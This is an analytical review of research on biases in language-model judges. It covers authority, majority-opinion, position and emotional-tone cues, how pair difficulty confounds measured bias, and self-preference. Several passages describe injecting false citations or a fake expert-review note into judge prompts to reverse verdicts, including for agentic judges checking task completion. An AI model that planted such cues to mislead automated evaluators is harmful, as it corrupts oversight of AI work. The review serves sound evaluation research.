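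In the authority test on Emerton-DPO, accuracy surprisingly rose by 8 points when a wrong answer had an expert's support. The researchers suggest that the citation prompted a more careful check. But the baseline in that test averaged 66%, compared with 69% to 75% in the other three tests. Measured against those baselines, the average gain shrinks to about 2 points. The two reasoning models still gain 7 and 12 points, which leaves some room for the researchers' explanation, while DeepSeek-V3 loses 11.

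Some entries also look like copying errors. In the majority-opinion test, R1-70b has the same three figures for history as for psychology: 75% before, 68% after and a robustness rate of 74%. DeepSeek-R1's figures also match across the two subjects (82%, 80% and 93%). The 18 April 2025 revision of *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* still contains both repetitions. In the authority and distraction tests, DeepSeek-R1's baseline was only 69% and 74% for history but 82% both times for psychology, so the psychology figures have probably replaced the true ones for history. The error would hardly affect the conclusion, because the other three judges changed by 3 points or less in history.

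A simple rule exposes a different problem. Accuracy can't fall by more than the share of verdicts that changed, because every lost point requires at least one changed verdict in a hundred:

|accuracy before − accuracy after| ≤ 1 − robustness rate.

Two of Llama's results break this rule. On Truthy-DPO, majority opinion lowered its accuracy by 28 points but changed only 19% of its verdicts. On Py-DPO, accuracy fell by 30 points and 23% of verdicts changed. Either the researchers calculated accuracy and robustness from different runs, or some of the numbers are wrong. The text also gives DeepSeek-R1 an 18-point loss from distraction on Emerton-DPO, but 18 is the average for all five judges, and DeepSeek-R1 lost 12.

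These faults make the study's small differences unusable. But they can't easily explain the contrast on majority opinion, which is very large and appears in many separate entries.

### Remedies that reveal the answer

The study also tested three remedies on Truthy-DPO and chemistry. One prompt warned the judge about the specific bias, another told it to reflect on whether it was biased, and the third gave it five worked examples of resisting the cue. The table shows the five judges' average accuracy.

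| | Without a cue | With the cue | Warning | Self-reflection | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority opinion, Truthy-DPO | 64% | 47% | 66% | 57% | 74% |
| Majority opinion, chemistry | 50% | 50% | 48% | 58% | 54% |
| Authority, Truthy-DPO | 65% | 64% | 66% | 65% | 78% |
| Authority, chemistry | 55% | 39% | 53% | 55% | 51% |

The researchers conclude that examples work best on preference tasks and self-reflection works best on factual ones. But on Truthy-DPO, the examples raised accuracy to 10 and 13 points above its level without any cue, and removing the bias alone should only return accuracy to that level.

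A likely reason is that the judge can infer the label from the cue, as it could from the fake citations in the tests with warnings. The published examples for majority opinion and authority both attach the false support to a wrong answer. A judge that rejects the supported answer is left with only the right one when there are two options, but with nine when there are ten. The difference between the data types would then come from the number of options. However, with examples, Llama scored 81% on chemistry under majority opinion, compared with 35% without a cue, and none of these explanations can account for so large a gain.

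### A closer comparison with two options everywhere

*Towards Evaluting Fake Reasoning Bias in Language Models* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by several of the same researchers, removed the difference in the number of options by reducing each factual question to the correct option and one randomly chosen wrong option. It used the same four preference sets and the same four MMLU-Pro subjects, with 100 items from each. Of the studies discussed here, it comes closest to a properly crossed design.

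They tested 17 models with six cues that imitate reasoning. Three are short phrases, such as "Let me think", placed between the answers, and the wrong answer always comes second. The other three are longer arguments for the wrong answer, placed after both answers. The simplest is a claim that most experts agree with the wrong answer, so it resembles the earlier authority and majority cues.

The short phrases lowered accuracy on preference data by 10 to 15 points in the most vulnerable cases, while the loss on factual pairs was typically 2 to 9 points. OpenAI's o1, for example, stayed highly accurate on factual pairs but fell from 79% to 65% on preference data. Of the longer passages, the brief appeal to experts was the most damaging. Reasoning models had a robustness rate of 40% against it on preference data, compared with 60% against a passage that began with feigned reflection.

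These results suggest that the number of options didn't fully explain the earlier contrast. They also cast doubt on the earlier result for authority, since an appeal to experts no longer seems to do more harm on factual questions. However, the wording changed along with the number of options, and "most experts agree" appeals as much to majority opinion as to authority.

The pairs still differ in other ways. A random wrong option from a list of ten may be easy to dismiss, whereas the rejected answer in a preference pair is a complete reply that may be nearly as good as the chosen one. The factual options are often a number or a short phrase, so judging them is closer to taking an exam than to comparing answers. Wang and colleagues also report no consistency rate, which matters because a judge's verdict can change between runs at a temperature of 0.7.

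In a smaller test on 100 history pairs, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 kept 62% of its verdicts (its robustness rate) when "let me think" appeared between the options. But its accuracy without the phrase was only 53%, where guessing would give 50%, so many of its verdicts would have changed anyway. GPT-4o was 89% accurate without the phrase and kept 99% of its verdicts. Such differences in accuracy may partly explain the finding that ordinary models resist these cues better than reasoning models. The figures for o1 are again inconsistent, because its accuracy fell by 6 points while only 4% of its verdicts reportedly changed, and accuracy can't fall by more than the share of verdicts that change.

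With the short phrases, warnings and self-reflection prompts raised accuracy on chemistry by 6 to 10 points. They mostly failed on Truthy-DPO, where self-reflection lowered reasoning models' accuracy by up to 8 points. The earlier study had found gains on Truthy-DPO when the cue was a majority opinion. The two results are compatible if the benefit depends on whether the cue reveals the wrong answer. A judge warned to distrust the majority can identify which answer to reject, whereas "let me think" doesn't openly support either answer.

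### Later test suites keep the confound

Later collections of bias tests have mostly gone back to assigning each cue to one kind of data.

| Cue | Ye and colleagues (CALM) | Yang and colleagues | Yin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Factual | Factual | Factual |
| Emotional tone | Factual | Factual | Factual |
| Position | Preference | Preference | Preference |
| Majority opinion | Preference | Preference | Preference |
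| Authority | Preference | Not tested | Factual |
| Confident wording | Not tested | Not tested | Factual |
| Formatting | Not tested | Not tested | Factual |

There are practical reasons for testing different cues on different datasets. It is easier to lengthen a worse answer without improving it when the question has a definite answer, and position can be tested on any pair of answers. But this means that anyone comparing results across datasets is also comparing the effects of different cues.

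Yang and colleagues found the opposite order from CALM's. They measured the share of all examples that judges got right at first and wrong after the change, averaged over eight judges. On factual data, the share was 31.3% for length and 15.0% for emotional tone. On Chatbot Arena votes, it was 12.9% for position and 12.5% for majority opinion. Someone who read only this study could conclude that judges are swayed more on factual questions.

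That conclusion would be no more reliable than CALM's. The length test cut the right answer down to a bare number, a far more drastic change than CALM's padding of the worse answer. The emotional-tone test used three or four options and changed both the right one, to sound sad or frustrated, and the wrong ones, to sound happy. The position figure also leaves out verdicts that went from wrong to right after the swap, although these are equally good evidence of position bias.

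Yin and colleagues reused those four tests and added three on factual data. They moved authority from preference data to questions from TruthfulQA, and tested formatting on mathematics problems. Authority is the only cue in the table that has been tested on both kinds of data, but the two results can't be compared. CALM added a citation to an answer and counted changed verdicts, while Yin and colleagues rewrote wrong answers with citations and scholarly jargon and reported accuracy only with the cue present. They acknowledge that their results on the new cues may not transfer to subjective tasks such as creative writing.

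In their majority-opinion test on Chatbot Arena, the prompt claimed that 90% of people preferred the answer that had lost the vote, but Claude Opus 4.6 still agreed with the real vote in 95.4% of pairs. That is more agreement than individual votes normally allow, so the apparent near-perfect resistance deserves a second look. On MT-Bench, even an ideal judge could expect to match at most about 89% of individual votes, and there is little reason to think Arena votes are more consistent.

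The 500 pairs may be unusually clear, or the judge may have seen the votes in training. Another possible explanation is that the cue always names the losing answer, so a judge could match the vote just by rejecting that answer. Gemma 4 26B's accuracy rose from 90.2% to 95.8% when the prompt warned it about majority opinion, as one would expect if the warning helped it reject the named answer.

Researchers could settle this by also reporting accuracy on the same pairs without the cue and by attaching the false majority to the winning answer half the time. To isolate the effect of label type as well, they could collect human votes on pairs that already have a verified right answer, then score the same verdicts against both labels. The questions, answers, cues and judge would be the same, so any difference in the measured loss of accuracy would have to come from the labels.

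## How does the difficulty of a comparison change the measured bias?

Ye and colleagues suggested that they found more bias on preference data because the answers in those pairs were often close in quality. The answers in their factual pairs differed more clearly, so a cue was rarely enough to outweigh the difference. If this explanation is right, the measured bias depends on the quality gap, meaning how much better one answer seems to the judge than the other. The same judge and cue could then produce very different figures on two datasets just because one has more pairs of similar quality.

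### A simple model

A short formula expresses the idea. It is an illustration and doesn't come from fitting any data. Let *g* be the gap the judge perceives in favor of the right answer and *b* the pull of a cue on the wrong one. The chance of a right verdict is

*P*(right) = σ(*g* − *b*),

where σ is again the S-shaped curve. With a pull of 1, the error rates are:

| Perceived gap | Error without the cue | Error with the cue | Rise in points | Ratio |
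|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 73.1% | 23.1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 26.9% | 50.0% | 23.1 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 11.9% | 26.9% | 15.0 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 4.7% | 11.9% | 7.2 | 2.5 |

The underlying bias is the same in every row, but the measured bias would be three times as large on evenly matched pairs as on pairs with a gap of 3.

Without the cue, this is the Bradley–Terry formula applied to two answers instead of two models. In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) use it to argue that changed verdicts on close pairs are expected and do little harm to a ranking. A changed verdict on a pair that people rank far apart is much better evidence of a bad judge.

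### Do close calls change more often?

To test the explanation, researchers need to know how sure a judge was before they added the cue. Decision models make this easy because they return a probability for each answer. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) ran CALM's tests on eight decision models and seven LLM judges in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*. Excluding two tests that I discuss below, cues changed 30% of the decision models' verdicts when the original probability was under 0.6, but only 3% when it was over 0.9. In a regression that controlled for the test, the model and the source of the pair, each extra 0.1 of confidence roughly halved the odds of a change.

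A fake citation, a claimed majority, an emotional tone and a swap of positions also each moved the typical decision model's probability by more than 0.10 without changing its verdict on 19% to 24% of prompts. Repeating a prompt moved it by about 0.003. A judge can therefore have a high robustness rate on easy pairs and still be subject to a pull strong enough to change its verdicts on harder ones. In the model above, a pull of 1 overturns a verdict given with 70% probability but not one given with 75%.

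For position bias, the evidence depends on how researchers measure the quality gap between answers. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024) tested 15 judges in *Judging the Judges* (not Soumik's paper of the same name) and found that the gap strongly affected consistency. But they calculated the gap from the judges' own verdicts, as the distance between a model's win rate and one half, and counted each inconsistent pair as half a win.

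Measuring the gap this way produces part of the result by itself, because a judge's reversals shrink the gap. Suppose a consistent judge prefers one model's answers in 80 of 100 pairs, so the win rate is 0.30 above an even split. Another judge reverses its verdict on 50 of the same pairs when the order changes, and prefers the same model in 40 of the other 50. With each reversal counted as half a win, the win rate is 65% and the gap is only 0.15, although the answers are identical.

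Brocai and Becker avoided this by using human ratings to measure the gap. Six judges compared pairs of school texts that teachers had ranked by readability, and pairs of student essays that people had scored. In both collections, all six judges were more consistent on the quarter of pairs with the largest gaps than on the quarter with the smallest. On the school texts, GPT-5.4 mini picked the same text in both orders for 66% of the pairs in the smallest-gap quarter and 96% in the largest-gap quarter. *Language Models Should be Used to Surface the Unwritten Code of Science* (2025) found a weak form of the same relationship when a model compared scientific papers with different review scores.

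Some well-known figures for position bias come from comparing answers of similar quality. Zheng and colleagues had one model answer each question twice. Yagubyan chose close pairs, and GPT-4o-mini usually favored the first answer in 21 of 29 cases. Both results probably overstate the bias on an ordinary mix of answers.

### Clear comparisons can change too

The two tests left aside earlier don't fit the explanation nearly as well. They gave the better answer an emotional tone or a fake citation, and both changed even confident verdicts. Although these pairs were among the easiest in the study, the emotional tone lowered the median decision model's accuracy from 99% to 42%, and the median 2026 LLM judge's from 97% to 30%.

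The formula fits this result only if the pull is very strong. Going from 99% to 42% requires a pull of about 4.9, while the fake citation, which lowered accuracy from 66% to 41%, requires only about 1.0. A strong enough cue can overcome almost any gap, so the rule that cues fail against clear gaps can hold only for weak cues.

Another possibility is that the rewrite narrowed the quality gap between the answers. Lukassen and colleagues point out that both answers in CALM's factual pairs are correct, and the worse one is only less clear and coherent. That difference was easy to see, but a fearful or angry tone may make the better answer less clear too. Lukassen and colleagues note that only rewrites that keep clarity fixed could show how much of the effect comes from tone.

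Some judges also give the wrong verdict after finding evidence for the right one. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) tested judges that can run code and query databases to check whether an AI agent completed a task. They added a false note to the prompt that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and reached the opposite verdict. Across four judges and five datasets, the note reversed up to 40% of the verdicts that had been correct without it. In one case, the judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had been moved, as the task required, but still failed the agent.

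Another model compared the judges' work with and without the note. For the two Claude judges, it classified 67% and 75% of the harmful changes as cases where the judge investigated, stated the right conclusion and then deferred to the expert. A small perceived gap can't explain these cases. But the classification relies on the judges' stated reasoning, which may not reflect what decided the verdict.

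Brown and colleagues also found that the Claude judges changed more verdicts when they investigated for longer. They take this as a sign that investigation gives no protection. But harder tasks probably take longer to investigate, so difficulty could also explain the correlation. The judges changed fewer verdicts on software tasks with tests they could run. This would fit the gap explanation, but Brown and colleagues didn't measure how easy each task was to verify.

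### Why did mathematics move most?

In *BiasScope*, mathematics was the easiest subject for every judge before injection, but its average error rose most. Error rose by an average of 3.5 points in the eight combinations of judge and subject with an original error rate of at least 47%, and by 11.3 points in the five combinations below 33%, all of them in mathematics.

The simple model predicts nearly the reverse. A pull of about 0.25 accounts for the average increase in error in coding, knowledge and reasoning, but it would raise the error in mathematics by only 5.6 points, about half the observed increase.

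Lai and colleagues suggest that a judge guesses when a task is beyond it, so a cue has little effect. But a judge that can't tell two answers apart should be the easiest to sway, so guessing explains the small effect only if the judge also ignores the cue. This can happen if the judge doesn't use the answers' content at all, for instance because it always picks the first one.

Suppose a judge ignores the content of a share *u* of the pairs. If the order is random, it gets half of those wrong, and a cue inside an answer can't change that. Its error rate is

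*u*/2 + (1 − *u*) · σ(*b* − *g*).

With a gap of 2 and a pull of 1 on the remaining pairs, an easier and a harder subject might look like this:

| Subject | Content ignored | Error without the cue | Error with the cue | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | 50% | 31.0% | 38.4% | 7.5 |
| Harder | 90% | 46.2% | 47.7% | 1.5 |

The easier subject now moves more, as in *BiasScope*, because the judge reads more of the answers and therefore meets more of the cues.

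With the simplest prompt on JudgeBench, Mistral 7B nearly always picked the first answer. In Brocai and Becker's test on school texts, Gemma 3 4B chose the same text in both orders in only 22% of pairs, and when its choice changed with the order, it always favored the text that came first. A position bias this strong can hide how a judge responds to every other cue.

However, the added component predicts too large a rise in mathematics relative to the other subjects. If the gap and the pull are the same in every subject, error should rise in proportion to how far it originally was below 50%. That distance averages 18 points in mathematics and 5 in the other subjects, so error should have risen almost four times as much in mathematics, but it rose 1.8 times as much. Ignoring content also can't push error above 50%, yet error in coding reached an average of 54%. The judges probably ignored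 the content of some hard pairs and followed the cue on others. The cues may also have been more persuasive in mathematics, but four subjects are too few to separate these explanations.

A better test would show the judge each original pair in both orders before adding the cue. If the small effects occur because the judge ignores the content, they should be concentrated in the pairs where it picks the same position in both orders.

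### Ceilings, floors and scales

Accuracy can't rise above 100% or fall below zero, so how far it can move depends on where it starts. Lukassen and colleagues' results for the median 2026 LLM judge show how much this matters.

| Cue | Accuracy without the cue | Cue on the worse answer | Cue on the better answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional tone | 97% | 99% | 30% |
| Padding | 97% | 98% | 85% |
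| Fake citation | 67% | 89% | 31% |

These judges mark down answers with any of the three cues. When the cue is on the worse answer, the citation raises accuracy by 22 points and the tone raises it by only 2, but accuracy could rise by only 3 points in the tone test. When the cue is on the better answer, the tone lowers accuracy far more than the citation does. A researcher who tested the cues only on worse answers would wrongly conclude that the citation biases these judges more.

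The choice of scale can also change which domain shows the larger increase in error. In *BiasScope*, the error of Qwen2.5 14B rose from 30.4% to 40.3% in mathematics and from 41.1% to 51.8% in coding. The increase was larger in coding when measured in percentage points (10.7 versus 9.9), but larger in mathematics when measured relative to the starting error (33% versus 26%).

| Scale | Mathematics | Coding |
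|---|---|---|
| Rise in points | 9.9 | 10.7 |
| Ratio of error rates | 1.33 | 1.26 |
| Rise in log-odds | 0.44 | 0.43 |

Coding is more affected in points, mathematics is more affected as a ratio, and the two are about equal in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of wrong to right verdicts. Averaged across all seven judges, mathematics comes first on all three scales.

Percentage points are best for measuring how many extra mistakes a cue causes on a particular dataset. Log-odds are better for comparing pulls, since in the simple model a pull of 1 adds exactly 1 to the log-odds of an error at any gap. But this holds for the overall error rate only if all pairs have the same gap. If half the pairs have a gap of 0 and half a gap of 3, a pull of 1 raises the overall error rate from 27.4% to 42.5%, an increase of only 0.67 in log-odds. Cues will therefore seem weaker in a dataset with a wider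 spread of difficulty.

### Solving and judging

A judge may find no difference in quality between two answers because it can't solve the problem itself. In the comparison by Tan and colleagues mentioned earlier, GPT-4o solved 54.6% of the problems and judged 56.6% of the answer pairs correctly. These overall rates are similar, but the results differ greatly between subjects.

| Model | Coding: solved | Coding: judged | Mathematics: solved | Mathematics: judged |
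|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73.8% | 59.5% | 58.9% | 75.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.1% | 64.3% | 60.7% | 66.1% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 66.7% | 50.0% | 67.9%* | 69.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 64.3% | 26.2% | 37.5% | 64.3% |

*The paper gives 63.3% for mathematics and 67.9% for reasoning. It seems to have swapped the two, because 38 of the 56 mathematics questions is 67.9% and 62 of the 98 reasoning questions is 63.3%.

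In coding, all four models scored higher as solvers than as judges. In mathematics they scored higher as judges, though Llama's lead was a single question. Tan and colleagues infer that mistakes in mathematics are easier to spot, while programs are hard to evaluate. Position bias may also have contributed, since a judge had to be right in both orders and a solver needed only one correct answer. Because of this difference in scoring, equal percentages may not mean equal ability. JudgeBench also kept only questions with mixed results, which pulled GPT-4o's solving score toward the middle.

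Position bias is hard to separate from lack of ability. Across eight judges in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), accuracy on LLMBar had a correlation of −0.96 with the share of verdicts that changed when the order of the answers was swapped. This could mean that better judges have less position bias, or that they have the same bias but detect larger differences in quality between the answers.

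Researchers could have the judge solve each question several times, then report the cue's effect separately for the questions it reliably solves. If a fake citation still misleads the judge on those questions, lack of knowledge is unlikely to be the reason. But the coding results show that a model can often solve a problem and still misjudge answers to it, so the judge's solving score doesn't measure how large a gap it perceives between the answers.

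Brown and colleagues looked only at verdicts that were right before injection, but some of those were right by luck and can change on a rerun even without a cue. If a judge is right in 90% of runs on a pair, 10% of its right verdicts will be wrong on a rerun. Brown and colleagues took the majority of three runs both before and after injection, which reduces this share to about 3%, but it stays at 50% for a judge that guesses.

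### Matching pairs on difficulty

Differences in difficulty alone could produce a contrast like CALM's. Take a cue that changes 30% of uncertain verdicts and 3% of confident ones, whatever the kind of data. If 40% of the verdicts on preference pairs are uncertain but only 5% of those on factual pairs, the cue changes

0.40 × 30% + 0.60 × 3% = 13.8% of the preference verdicts and

0.05 × 30% + 0.95 × 3% = 4.4% of the factual ones.

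The judge looks three times as biased on preference data as on data with verifiable answers, even though the cue affects it equally on equally difficult pairs. Researchers can remove this difference by grouping the pairs in both sets by the judge's confidence before the cue was added, comparing the cue's effect at each confidence level, and averaging the effects using the same proportion of pairs at each level for both sets. If 20% of the verdicts in each set are uncertain, the measured bias is 8.4% in both.

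Repeated runs in both orders can measure the confidence of a judge that writes text. These runs should be separate from the ones used to count verdict changes, or a lucky first verdict will affect both the confidence measure and the count. Another judge's confidence may also work. Lukassen and colleagues found that decision models and LLM judges tend to change their verdicts on the same prompts, so a cheap decision model could sort the pairs for an expensive judge.

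Agreement with the label is a weaker measure of difficulty. *JudgeProfile* divided its pairs by whether two judges matched the reference label. When both judges rejected the label, they still agreed with each other on 91% of their order-consistent verdicts about individual attributes of the answers, compared with 92% when both accepted it. Many of the pairs with rejected labels may therefore have been clear to the judges but labeled by a different standard. Zhou and colleagues similarly dropped altered pairs on which Gemini 2.5 Pro disagreed with the label, but a pair that is easy for Gemini can still be hard for a smaller judge.

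Equal confidence need not mean equal difficulty. One decision model, Solar, averaged 90% confidence in its verdicts on preference pairs but agreed with only 67% of the labels. The gap a judge perceives between two answers can also include a bias. *From Calculation to Adjudication* (2024) found that, on mathematics pairs with one right and one wrong answer, judges did better when the right answer came from the stronger model. The paper suggests that stronger models write more convincingly. Matching comparisons on confidence would treat that advantage as part of the difficulty.

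None of the studies discussed so far has tested the same cue on verifiable and preference pairs matched for difficulty. Lukassen and colleagues come closest, since their regression adjusts for confidence, but each of their tests used only factual pairs or only preference pairs. They warn that comparisons between the two also reflect differences in the items. Even after the adjustment, results differed between preference datasets. The odds of a changed verdict on Py-DPO, which pairs tested code with code by open models, were 0.40 times those on Emerton-DPO, which pairs answers by GPT-4 and GPT-4-Turbo. A matched study would therefore need several datasets of each kind, so that the effect of one unusual dataset isn't mistaken for a difference between verifiable and preference labels.

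## When a judge favours its own answer, is that bias or merit?

A judge may rank its own answer above a rival's because it wrote that answer or because the answer is better. The first studies of self-preference could not separate the two. Studies using answer keys then found that strong models' preference for their own answers is mostly justified, and later that much of the unjustified preference comes from mistakes the same judges also make about other models' answers.

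### News summaries and the better-writer objection

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B summarize 1,000 news articles from each of two datasets. Each model then compared its own summaries with those by the other models and by people, seeing each pair in both orders without being told who wrote which. All three models tended to prefer their own summaries.

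The models could also recognize their own summaries to some degree. GPT-4 did so with 73.5% accuracy. After training on 500 examples, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 did so more than 90% of the time. The versions that were better at recognizing their own summaries also preferred them more strongly, which Panickssery and colleagues took as initial evidence that models prefer their own text because they recognize it.

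If a judge favours its own answer because it recognizes the text, disguising the text should weaken the preference. Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, found that replacing a few words with synonyms did weaken it, but the preference recovered when they removed the differences in style more completely. They suggest that a model can recognize its own text by its meaning as well as its wording. The judge may also simply have agreed with what the text said.

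A model that writes better summaries should prefer its own, so the self-preference in the summary study could reflect merit. Panickssery and colleagues acknowledged that they had not controlled for quality, but they argued indirectly that it could not explain all of the preference. If GPT-4 prefers its own summary in 70% of pairs with GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 prefers its own in 60% of the same pairs, the two figures add up to more than 100%. On some pairs, then, each model prefers its own summary, and they can't both be right. The researchers found that the sum exceeded 100% for every pair of models.

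This shows that the judges disagree, but not that authorship is the reason. A model that prefers short summaries, whoever wrote them, will probably write short ones and so prefer its own.

### Legitimate and harmful self-preference

*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) studied the question using tasks with verifiable answers. Eleven judges from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families compared their own answers with those of seven opponents, from Llama 3.2 1B to GPT-4o. The tasks were 500 mathematics problems (MATH500), 1,000 multiple-choice knowledge questions (from MMLU) and programming problems (MBPP+). The main measures used only pairs in which exactly one answer was right.

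On those pairs, they define two rates:

- Legitimate share = (pairs in which the judge chose its own right answer) / (all pairs in which it chose its own answer)
- Harmful rate = (pairs in which the judge chose its own wrong answer) / (all pairs in which its own answer was wrong)

A judge's legitimate share and harmful rate can both be high because they have different denominators. Suppose a judge's own answer is right in 190 of 200 pairs, and it chooses that answer in 180 of those pairs and in 9 of the other 10. Its legitimate share is 180 of the 189 pairs where it chose itself, or 95%. Its harmful rate is 9 of the 10 pairs where its own answer was wrong, or 90%.

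On MATH500, Chen and colleagues give the legitimate share for Qwen2.5 72B, the largest Qwen judge, as 96.6%, although their full results list 97.3% for this model and 96.6% for Llama 3.3 70B. When the Qwen judge's answer was wrong and its opponent's was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time. Chen and colleagues conclude that strong models favor themselves mostly for good reason, but are also more likely to favor themselves when they are wrong.

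The legitimate share is a weaker measure of judging than it seems. Against Mistral 7B, Qwen2.5 72B had a legitimate share of 99.1%, yet it chose itself in every pair where its answer was wrong. Always choosing Qwen's answer without reading either one would also have scored about 99%, because Qwen's answer was nearly always the right one.

The 86% is fragile for a different reason. It is an unweighted average of the rates against seven opponents, which were 100% for five of them, 53% for GPT-4o and 50% for Mistral Small. Weak opponents rarely solve a problem that Qwen2.5 72B fails, so the rates against them are based on few problems. The published rates imply at most four for Mistral 7B, but that result counts as much in the average as the one against GPT-4o.

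Ties also make it difficult to compare small judges with large ones. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, and contradictory verdicts counted as a tie. By that rule, a judge that always picks the first answer has a harmful rate of zero. But the published rates don't seem to follow the rule. Qwen2.5 3B chose its own answer over GPT-4o's on 1.2% of MATH500 (six problems), yet its harmful rate against GPT-4o is 36.3%. Six or fewer such choices can't produce that percentage, so the harmful rates may leave ties out. Until that is clear, the finding that harmful self-preference grows with ability is uncertain.

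### Do better solvers make better judges?

Across the eleven judges, the share of problems a model solved correlated with its judging accuracy at 0.80 on MATH500, 0.71 on MMLU and 0.90 on MBPP+. Chen and colleagues therefore advise developers to test how well a model solves a kind of task before using it to judge answers to that kind of task.

The correlation of 0.71 is imprecise because it is based on only eleven models. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.19 to 0.92, and the true uncertainty is probably larger because this calculation treats models from the same family as independent.

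The design itself also produces some of the correlation, because one of the two answers is always the judge's own. Suppose an opponent solves 40% of problems, independently of which ones the judge solves. Among pairs with exactly one right answer, a judge that solves 50% of problems has the right answer 60% of the time, and a judge that solves 80% has it 86% of the time. If both judges always chose their own answers, those percentages would be their judging accuracy, and the better solver would look like a much better judge.

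Having judges assess other models' answers avoids this. For each question, *Do Before You Judge* (2025) records whether the judge can answer it and whether the judge correctly assesses another model's answer. It then calculates the correlation between the two, controlling for whether the other model's answer is correct. The control matters because some questions are easy for every model, and a judge that approves most answers will be right about those even if it doesn't understand them.

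*S2J* (2025) reports that models with similar solving ability judge about equally well, but often misjudge answers to problems they can solve. This agrees with JudgeBench's coding results, where models solved far more problems than they judged correctly.

The link may exist because judging without a reference answer amounts to solving the question again. *Competence, Not Accuracy* (2026) models judging on this assumption, for questions with a single answer and no rubric. In this model, the judge works out its own answer and checks whether the candidate answer matches. If this is right, a judge that repeats its earlier mistake will choose its own wrong answer because the two match, even if it can't identify the author.

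### Would the judge choose another model's wrong answer?

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that the harmful rate mixes self-preference with inability to judge. A judge that can't tell which of two answers is right may guess. It will then pick its own wrong answer half the time, even if it has no preference for itself.

They begin by taking apart a simple measure of bias, the share of pairs in which a judge chooses itself minus the share in which its answer really is better. Let *A* be the share of pairs in which the judge's answer is better, *H* the harmful rate, and *L* the rate at which it chooses its own answer when that answer is better. (*L* is not the legitimate share defined above, which counts only the pairs in which the judge chose itself.) Then

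Bias = (1 − *A*) · *H* − *A* · (1 − *L*).

The first term is credit the judge gives itself without earning it, and the second is credit it earned but failed to give. With *A* = 0.8, *H* = 0.6 and *L* = 0.95,

Bias = 0.2 × 0.6 − 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.12 − 0.04 = 0.08.

The judge chooses itself in 88% of pairs and deserves to win 80%.

This total can hide a bias or show one that doesn't exist. If *L* falls to 0.85, the terms cancel to zero, although the judge still picks its own answer in 60% of the pairs where that answer is wrong. A judge that tosses a coin has *H* = *L* = 0.5, so its measured bias is 0.5 − *A*. It would appear to favour itself by 20 points if it wins 30% of pairs on merit, and to disfavour itself by 30 points if it wins 80%.

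Roytburg and colleagues therefore concentrate on *H* and compare it with a baseline. They take a question on which the judge's answer was worse than an opponent's, and look for other models whose answers were also worse than that opponent's. The judge then compares one of those answers with the same opponent's answer. The measure of self-preference is the surplus:

Surplus = (probability of choosing its own worse answer) − (probability of choosing another model's worse answer).

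On MMLU, for example, Qwen2.5 7B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 52.8% and other models' wrong answers 42.5%. The difference is 10.3 points, about a fifth of the 52.8%.

They applied this baseline to four earlier studies, including the three described above, with 16 judges, nine datasets and 37,448 comparisons. On average, 89.6% of the measured self-preference disappeared, and about half of the results were no longer statistically significant. The next table covers six of the datasets.

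| Dataset | Task | Average reduction | Judges with a significant surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | Mathematics | 99% | 2 of 11 |
| MMLU | Knowledge | 93%* | 7 of 11 |
| MBPP+ | Programming | 89% | 7 of 11 |
| WMT19 | Translation | 83% | 3 of 3 |
| AlpacaEval | Following instructions | 79% | 5 of 8 |
| TruthfulQA | Truthfulness | 68% | 3 of 3 |

*Calculated here from the results for each judge, in the same way as the other averages.

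The averages make the effect look more complete than it is. A reduction exceeds 100% when a judge prefers other models' wrong answers to its own, and these cases offset the judges that still favor themselves. On MATH500, seven of the eleven reductions were above 100%, and counting those as exactly 100% lowers the average from 99% to 92%. Qwen2.5 72B still had a surplus of 20 points on MATH500, down from 54.

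The problem is clearer on MMLU. The average reduction there is larger than for programming, yet Llama 3.3 70B was still 23 points more likely to choose its own wrong answers than other models', and Qwen2.5 72B was 19 points more likely. Llama 3.2 3B was 13 points less likely. Roytburg and colleagues suggest that judges may respond to a persuasive style they acquired in training, but didn't test this.

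### How good is the matching?

The strongest judges seldom fail, so there are few cases in which to measure their self-preference. Qwen2.5 72B had 20 failures on MATH500, 45 on MBPP+ and 50 on MMLU. The reported *p*-value for its 20-point surplus on MATH500 implies a 95% interval from roughly 10 to 30 points. This is good evidence of some self-preference, but the size of the effect remains uncertain.

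Two wrong answers may also differ in quality. A 72-billion-parameter model's mistake may be subtler than a 3-billion-parameter model's mistake on the same question. A strong judge could then favour its own wrong answer because it is more convincing, and a weak judge could favour other models' wrong answers for the same reason. This would produce the pattern on MMLU, where the large models had a surplus and the smallest Llama had a deficit.

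Roytburg and colleagues checked the matching by restricting the comparison first to other models' answers with the same wrong final result as the judge's, then to answers from the two models closest to the judge in overall accuracy. The table gives the surplus in points, averaged over MATH500, MBPP+ and MMLU, for the three judges with the largest values in the first check.

| Judge | All matched answers | Same wrong result | Two closest models |
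|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.4 | 13.5 | 2.1 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 11.6 | 11.8 | 3.9 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 12.8 | 7.9 | 7.9 |

They call the results consistent, and all of these values are positive. But the surplus depends heavily on the matching. It falls for all three judges when the other answers come from models of similar ability. This suggests that differences in quality inflated it, although the standard errors in that column are 3 to 4 points.

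These judges preferred their own answer even when the other answer had the same wrong result. Agreement with that result can't fully explain the preference, because a judge that merely solved the question again and repeated its mistake should accept the result from any model.

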